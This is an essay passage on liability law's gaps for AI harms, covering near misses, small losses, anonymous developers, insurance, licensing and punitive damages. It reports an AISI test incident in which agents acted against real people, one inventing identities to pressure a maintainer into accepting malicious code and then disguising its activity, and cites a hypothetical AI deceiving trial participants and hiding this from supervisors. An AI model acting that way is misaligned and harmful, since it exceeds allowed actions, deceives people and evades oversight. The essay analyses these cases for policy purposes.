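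*Rosenbach* supports the stronger claim less than it may seem to. One mother's lawsuit over a thumbprint helped users who sued over faceprints, but the state's legislators had already created the right to sue, and many other claimants were relying on it. If the Rosenbachs had settled, someone else would probably have taken the same question to the court before long. Legislators could also change the result, as they did when they limited damages for repeated scans.

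The Bundeskartellamt's influence is harder to attribute to chance. Its decision brought the combining of personal data under competition law, and the EU's Digital Markets Act then adopted a rule that, according to the Bundeskartellamt, draws on the issues in the case. In 2025 the consumer association in Cologne used that rule to challenge Meta's plan to train AI on users' posts, but lost. If only a data protection authority had acted, the association might not have had this argument.

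A complainant is most likely to establish the law for others if the case produces a ruling that other courts must follow or persuades legislators to act. This favours regulators, states and campaign groups, which can pursue a case for years and refuse a settlement. Families have good reasons to settle, but if they do, the next family may have to argue the same point again. For example, Garcia persuaded a judge to treat Character.AI as a product, but the Raines still have to persuade another judge that ChatGPT is one.

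## AI harms that nobody is well placed to bring

The Raines at least have a claim to argue. Some AI harms never lead to a claim because they lack something most bodies of law require, such as an injury, a known defendant or a company that can pay.

| Situation | What is missing | Who comes closest to a claim |
|---|---|---|
| A near miss | An injury | An official who can show that a company misdescribed its safeguards |
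| Small losses spread over millions | A claim worth bringing | An attorney general, or a class with fixed damages |
| Victims who depend on the company | Someone willing to complain | A regulator or campaign group |
| No known or reachable developer | A defendant | A victim who can sue a supplier closer to home |
| Several companies' agents together | A wrong by any one company | Whoever runs the market where it happened |
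| A state with immunity | A court with power over the defendant | A victim in a country with narrower immunity |
| A disaster too large to compensate | A remedy that anyone can pay | Victims, who may win a judgment they cannot collect |

### A hack that hurt nobody

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, was testing how well seven AI models could hack. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran one challenge 122 times on simulated networks, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

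In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake.

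Suppose the maintainer lost an afternoon to this. Fraud normally requires a victim who believed the lie and lost something by acting on it, and the maintainer didn't believe it. Hacking laws require entry without permission, but anyone may propose a change to a public project. GitHub, which hosts the project, confirmed that the agents broke its terms of service, so GitHub might have a contract claim, though it would be worth almost nothing. The maintainer's best claim may be under British data protection law, which compensates distress, because the agent gathered information about the maintainers to manipulate them. The maintainer would still have to persuade a court that AISI was responsible for the agent's research, which AISI had never asked for.

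Even without a claimant, AISI shut the tests down within an hour of the alert, told GitHub and the people affected, and promised to monitor future tests as they run. Anthropic called for a wider discussion of how to test such agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). But the public knows about the incident because AISI chose to publish it, and by its own account several attempts failed only because somebody was careful. Tort law would become useful only once a less careful maintainer had approved the code.

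### Small losses and reluctant victims

Suppose a shopping assistant steers people towards slightly more expensive products because the sellers pay it commission. If this costs each of five million users $2 a year, they lose $10 million in total, but nobody hires a lawyer over $2, and an arbitration clause may rule out a class action. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that a system built on lawsuits after the event will underserve such groups. Negligence law is little help because, as Musser's *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (2025) explains, it does not generally make developers pay for purely economic losses from bad code. An attorney general could sue under consumer law, so the main difficulty is noticing the loss. Other losses can't be divided into individual shares. If fake videos make it easier for politicians to dismiss real ones, everyone is slightly worse off, but nobody can say by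 how much.

Some people know that a company has harmed them and still don't complain. Software companies disclaim liability in terms that customers cannot negotiate, although courts threw out similar disclaimers for physical products decades ago, according to *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. A small firm that runs its bookings and accounting on one company's AI may also fear losing its account if it complains. Even Hugging Face, which is much larger, had commercial reasons not to sue OpenAI.

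Dependence can also be emotional. In February 2023, the same month Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika, the app's maker removed its erotic role-play feature. Many users were distraught, and the company restored the feature for existing users in March. People who depend on a companion chatbot may reasonably fear losing it if they complain. A regulator can act without them, but the best evidence is in their conversations, which they would have to hand over.

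### Nobody to sue

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download and alter the model. If an unknown person strips out the safeguards and a blackmailer uses the result, the victim may be unable to find either of them, though the original developer is easier to find. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) thinks a company could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of its open model to build a bioweapon. He does not think the same of a longer chain, in which the open model helps Chinese laboratories catch up, OpenAI rushes out a system in response, and that system hurts someone.

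A known developer may still be out of reach, as European regulators found with Clearview. The EU's new Product Liability Directive partly solves this by letting victims sue an importer, or the manufacturer's representative in the EU. It also allows member states to set up compensation schemes for people who have nobody to sue. However, it excludes free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

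AISI's test also produced a small example of harm by several agents. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, and agents in later runs found and used them. AISI was running all of the agents, so it had to answer for all of them. If they had belonged to different companies, a victim might not know whose agent did the damage. Courts can deal with this uncertainty when every company was careless. In a 1948 case where two hunters had both fired carelessly towards a third man, California's highest court made each hunter prove that he had not fired the shot that hit the man.

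The law has no ready answer when every company took reasonable care and the harm came from the way their agents interacted. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour, partly because trading programs from many firms were reacting to one another. Exchanges and regulators cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, and they could do so without blaming any firm because the markets had rules for clearly erroneous trades. No exchange can undo the deals of AI agents that buy goods or negotiate contracts on the open internet.

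When the user is a state, the victim may know whom to blame, but immunity may still prevent a lawsuit. In 2017 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to hear an American's claim that Ethiopia had put spyware on his computer in Maryland. The US statute on foreign state immunity has an exception for injuries in the United States, but the court held that it applies only if the whole wrong takes place there, and Ethiopia had planned the spying abroad. In 2022 an English judge let the satirist Ghanem Al-Masarir sue Saudi Arabia over spyware on his phones, so immunity can depend on where the victim lives. If an American maintainer sued the British government in a US court over AISI's agents, the same US statute would also preserve immunity for claims of deceit. In Britain, people can sue their own government for most ordinary wrongs.

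### When the damage exceeds the company

A company can lose no more than it has. If it is worth $50 billion, a disaster costing $100 billion and one costing $1 trillion are equally bad for its shareholders, so the threat of damages gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger one. Insurance adds little to what it can pay. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that OpenAI's cover is capped at roughly $300 million.

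A proposal in Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make the leading AI companies share any damages a rival cannot pay. Suppose a disaster costs $100 billion, the company responsible can pay $40 billion, and four others split the rest equally. Each owes $15 billion, so each has a reason to check what the others are doing and to share tools that make models safer. Regulators cannot keep pace with the technology, according to a Lawfare article by the same author. American nuclear law has a similar rule, under which an accident at one plant can cost the owners of other reactors more than $150 million per reactor. But nuclear operators can inspect one another's plants, while AI companies guard their methods closely. Without inspection, a careful company would just be paying for a careless one. Cooperation among rivals might also lead them to agree on prices or on keeping newcomers out.

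### Tort law since 2024

RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024), published shortly before the first chatbot death cases, examines how existing law would apply to developers whose models cause large-scale harm. It describes a substantial legal risk, especially for companies that neglect safety testing, but also great uncertainty about how judges in fifty states would apply old rules. In October 2024, the American Law Institute (ALI), whose summaries of the law many judges follow, approved a project on the subject. ALI lists Ramakrishnan as a participant.

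The lawsuits since then have tested tort law mainly on individual deaths. Claimants over the Hugging Face hack, which is closer to RAND's subject, have mostly relied on consumer law and nuisance. Negligence was a poor fit because the victim's loss was purely financial. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that judges should extend negligence to economic and emotional injury when a model does something that would be serious wrongdoing if a person did it.

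He also suggests borrowing the malfunction doctrine from product liability. If a new car's brakes fail on an ordinary road, a jury may infer a defect without knowing which part was faulty. Hugging Face could likewise ask a jury to infer carelessness from the break-in itself, without identifying the decision at OpenAI that caused it. Neither change would help a maintainer who spotted the malicious code in time.

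### Paying for the disaster that didn't happen

Weil wants companies that cause small harms to pay for the large disasters they risked as well. He would make them strictly liable and add punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. In his example, an AI system running a trial of a risky drug cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug harms 100 participants, who each lose $100,000. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. Since 0.2% of $1 trillion is $2 billion, the 100 participants split that amount, and each receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

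Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for cases in which the injuries differ:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is one person's punitive damages, and N is the expected cost of the disasters too large to compensate, here $2 billion. CP is that person's ordinary damages, and CT is the total for everyone the system harmed. EP measures how far precautions against the person's injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halve the risk of the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 10%. EA is the average of EP over all the injuries.

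Suppose the system deceived 50 of the 100 participants and injured the other 50 through a clerical error that mixed up their appointments. Deception has a value of 1 and clerical error 0.2, so the average is 0.6. Each deceived participant gets $2 billion × 0.01 × (1 ÷ 0.6), or about $33.3 million, and each victim of a clerical error gets about $6.7 million. The total is still $2 billion, but a company that prevents the deception saves five times as much as one that prevents only the clerical errors.

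The best argument for the scheme is that a company would face the cost of a catastrophe while it could still pay. Weil adds that any regulator also has to estimate the risk, and before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury can see how the system failed. The jury must still judge the risk as a reasonable company would have estimated it at the time.

The total depends heavily on the estimated chance of catastrophe. If the chance was 0.02%, the total falls from $2 billion to $200 million, and expert witnesses could easily disagree by more than a factor of ten. Weil concedes that US courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and dislike awards far larger than the compensation. Here the award would be 200 times the compensation. Legislators could remove the first obstacle, but the second comes partly from the Constitution. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that a jury may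 not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harm to people outside the case, and nearly all the victims of an imagined catastrophe are outside it. Weil's supporters can cite a 1993 decision in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages over a $19,000 loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim much more.

The formula gives strange results in a near miss like AISI's. If nobody has suffered compensable harm, there is nobody to pay. If one maintainer has lost $200 worth of time and nobody else has a claim, that maintainer's share is 100%, which could be $2 billion. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* suggests diverting part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund, which would reduce the windfall. His *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* accepts that companies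 might work on eliminating the small failures that lead to lawsuits while doing little about the large danger. The scheme also depends on a smaller case coming first, which would not happen if a catastrophe came without warning.

### Compulsory insurance and no-fault funds

Weil would also make insurance compulsory, with more cover for more dangerous models, to deal with companies that ignore distant lawsuits. A company that could not persuade an insurer or its own investors to bear the risk could not release the model. No victim would have to come forward, because the insurer would assess the risk before the release. CSIS argues that insurers have often regulated new risks before legislators did, and cites American fire codes, which grew out of the work of a body that insurers founded in 1896.

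At present, insurers are mostly pulling back from covering AI. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from business policies, according to CSIS. Specialist policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. One faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once, so an insurer cannot rely on the premiums of unaffected customers to pay for them. CSIS recommends that the federal government prepare to cover part of the largest losses, as it does for nuclear accidents. Weil objects that this would relieve AI companies of the risk they should be worrying about.

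Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers would make AI safer even if they covered AI harms. In cyber insurance, companies kept most attacks secret, so insurers had little data and relied on questionnaires that missed technical details. Insurers set premiums largely by revenue and industry, which gave customers little reward for better security. Lawyers sometimes kept the causes of an attack out of the record because those facts might help someone sue. Schwarcz and Wolff prefer reporting rules like those in SB 53, which could at least produce such data.

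Liability insurance also pays only when the policyholder is liable, which is why LawAI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) argue that insurance is unlikely to work without liability. Compulsory cover would therefore not help the maintainer. It would help the victims of a company that is liable but too poor to pay, up to the policy limit. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, adds that strict liability would be expensive. Many injured people already have health insurance, and if the company's insurer has to cover the same injury, customers pay for both policies.

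A no-fault fund could compensate people even when no company is liable. It is one of three approaches to harm by AI agents in ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), along with liability and immunity in return for audits. The United States has had such a fund for vaccine injuries since the 1980s, financed by a tax on each dose. A similar levy on AI companies could compensate someone harmed by an anonymous developer's model, or by several companies' agents that nobody ran carelessly. But the vaccine fund uses a table of known injuries, while a fund for AI would have to decide in each case whether a chatbot had caused a suicide. The fund would also give companies no incentive to be careful if their contributions did not depend on their conduct.

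### A regulator that can refuse

A licensing regulator would prohibit the most dangerous models until their developers had shown that the models were safe enough. Kaminski notes that the United States already treats medicines and nuclear reactors this way, although lawyers often describe such caution as European. Licensing needs no victim or lawsuit, and only prevention is useful where a disaster would be too large to compensate. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, want governance to rely mainly on regulation, with tort law filling the gaps until that regulation exists.

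Weil replies that nobody knows how to make a very capable model safe, so a regulator has no reliable standard to apply. Nuclear regulators did know how to make reactors safe, and he thinks their rules still almost entirely stifled the industry. A regulator that relies on companies for its expertise may also come to share their views. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a survey in which 24 US experts placed mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on who may develop AI among the least promising of 11 kinds of measure. The experts were judging political feasibility as well as merit, and answered in January and February 2025, well before AI agents began attacking strangers.

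A more practical objection to licensing public releases is that the agents in the 2026 incidents attacked during tests. Such a licence would not have covered OpenAI's internal experiments or AISI's specially configured versions. A regulator would also need power over testing, including testing by its own government.

### Citizen suits and rewards for informers

American environmental statutes offer another way to bring a case when there is no obvious victim. Under the Clean Water Act, people can sue a polluter themselves after 60 days' notice, unless the government is already pursuing the case. Penalties go to the Treasury, and successful claimants can recover their legal costs. Claimants in federal court still need standing, but the Supreme Court interpreted this requirement generously in 2000. It found that people had standing if they had stopped swimming and fishing in a South Carolina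 river because they reasonably feared a company's mercury discharges, even without proof that the discharges had harmed the river. A software maintainer who reasonably stopped accepting code from strangers for fear of AI agents might have a similar argument, but someone who simply worries about superintelligence would not.

The Clean Water Act lets citizens sue polluters and gives them evidence by requiring polluters to report their discharges publicly. Incident reports under California's SB 53 are not public, so adding citizen suits to that law would achieve little unless the reports were made public. Citizen suits could also encourage opportunistic claims. California already lets employees sue over labour violations on the state's behalf and share the penalties, but complaints from business groups about trivial claims led legislators to restrict the system in 2024.

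Paying informers deals with secrecy more directly. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial wrongdoing between 10% and 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. On the same terms, an informer could expect at most $300,000 from a single maximum penalty under SB 53, which is little for an engineer risking a career and valuable shares. A €600 million fine on a general-purpose model developer under the EU's AI Act would earn the informer at least €60 million. Romanosky and colleagues' experts rated incentives to find and disclose risks among the two most promising kinds of measure, though that category is wider than cash rewards. Large rewards might also tempt employees to wait until a problem had become serious enough to pay well, and rewarding employees would not help expose an anonymous developer who works alone.

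### What disappears when a harm becomes a risk

Insurance, licensing, the AI Act and SB 53 all treat AI harm as a risk to a whole population. Kaminski accepts that this suits some harms, especially those with unclear causes, but thinks legislators overlook what they lose by taking this approach. Regulators usually measure a risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its size, so harms that are hard to measure, such as a loss of dignity, tend to be left out. Averages also hide people who differ from the average. How much harm to accept is a political decision, but experts can present it as a technical one, which makes it harder for the public to contest.

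If a regulator allows hiring software to wrongly reject 2% of suitable applicants, and 100,000 suitable people apply, the software can reject 2,000 of them and the company will still have met the standard. The rejected applicants get nothing unless another law gives them a claim. If most of them are disabled, the 2% figure will not show it. A lawsuit by one of them might reveal this, because the company would have to hand over its records. Kaminski describes a feedback loop in which the facts that come out in lawsuits lead to better rules. Without lawsuits to learn from, regulators have to update their rules in other ways, often with help from the companies they regulate.

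She also objects that risk regulators usually assume people will use a technology and consider only how to repair it. This criticism applies less to licensing than to risk assessments, because a licensing body can refuse permission. Weil's scheme still lets injured people sue, but it relies on the same multiplication of probability and harm that she distrusts. Her argument is strongest where victims are identifiable, such as rejected applicants or dependent chatbot users. It is weaker for near misses, where nobody needs compensation, though investigating one would still teach regulators something.

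### Whether overlapping laws fill the gaps

Supporters of the current patchwork of laws can point to the Hugging Face hack. SB 53 did not cover it and the victim did not sue, but California could still use consumer law and nuisance. Under a single AI statute with a single enforcer, the state's options would have depended on how well the drafters had anticipated such cases. Many laws also mean many enforcers, so a company cannot escape by winning over one of them.

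Critics answer that the laws overlap where harms are already visible. At least half a dozen complainants took action against Clearview over the same photographs, while no one had a useful claim over AISI's agents. Overlap may also leave complainants under different laws competing for one company's remaining assets, as they now are in Character.AI's bankruptcy.

Overlapping laws give less protection when they fail for the same reason. Suppose there are five laws and each misses half of all harms. If their gaps are independent, only about 3% of harms escape all five. If they all miss the same half, because each requires an injured person, half of all harms escape. Near misses are closer to the second case, so a sixth law that also required an injury would add almost no protection. Small losses are closer to the first, because consumer law, data protection and competition law have different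 requirements.

Better cooperation between regulators could make better use of this second kind of overlap. In Britain, the competition, communications, data protection and financial regulators have worked together since 2020–21 through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. In 2024 the forum opened a trial service that gave businesses one answer to questions involving several regulators. The forum cannot itself investigate or fine anyone, and the service was for companies with new products, not for people with complaints.

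A single intake point would also let victims describe what happened without having to classify it. The FTC already pools consumers' fraud reports for law enforcement agencies nationwide, and a similar pool for AI might reveal that millions of people had each lost $2. CSIS proposes a national AI incident database modelled on the American aviation one, where pilots can report near misses confidentially and usually are not penalised for honest mistakes. The database would record attacks like those of AISI's agents, but somebody would still need the legal power to act on the reports.
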